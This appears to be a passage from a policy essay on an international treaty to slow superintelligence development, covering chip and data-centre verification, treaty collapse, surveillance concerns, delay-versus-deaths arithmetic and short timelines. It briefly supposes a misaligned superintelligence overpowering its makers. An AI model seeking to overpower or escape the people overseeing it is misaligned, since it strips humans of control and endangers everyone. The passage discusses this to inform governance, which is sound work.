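The physical part of verification looks manageable. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, only a few factories make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. It estimates the cost at 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect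 forbidden research, because they think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. That argument has weakened since 2025, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to being able to do much of the work of AI development. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

Treaties also break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after little more than two years. If an AI treaty collapsed after ten years, both sides would have far more chips to race with than when they signed it. Plan A would therefore have them destroy the data centres built since the deal began. Two quarrelling countries seem unlikely to both do this.

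Some critics fear the enforcement of a treaty more than the AI, because a state that tracks chips and interviews researchers could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

If superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it would also mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more. Extinction would kill eight billion, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points, even ignoring future generations. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate of the risk would need the delay to remove most of it, while someone who accepts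 Irving's 50% would need it to remove less than a tenth. Fewer people would die during the delay under Plan A, in which expert-level AI starts curing diseases years before superintelligence arrives, than under MIRI's treaty, which would stop general AI at roughly its present level or below.

Lack of time may be the greatest obstacle. A ban makes sense only if training can't yet reliably produce the right goals and a superintelligence could overpower its makers. It is urgent only if superintelligence may arrive soon, which would also leave less time to negotiate. Astral Codex Ten expects developing the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They therefore want the companies to pause first and governments to make a treaty afterwards. In July, staff at the leading companies asked the US government to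 help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo thinks it would take longer, because much of China's progress builds on American work and would slow too.
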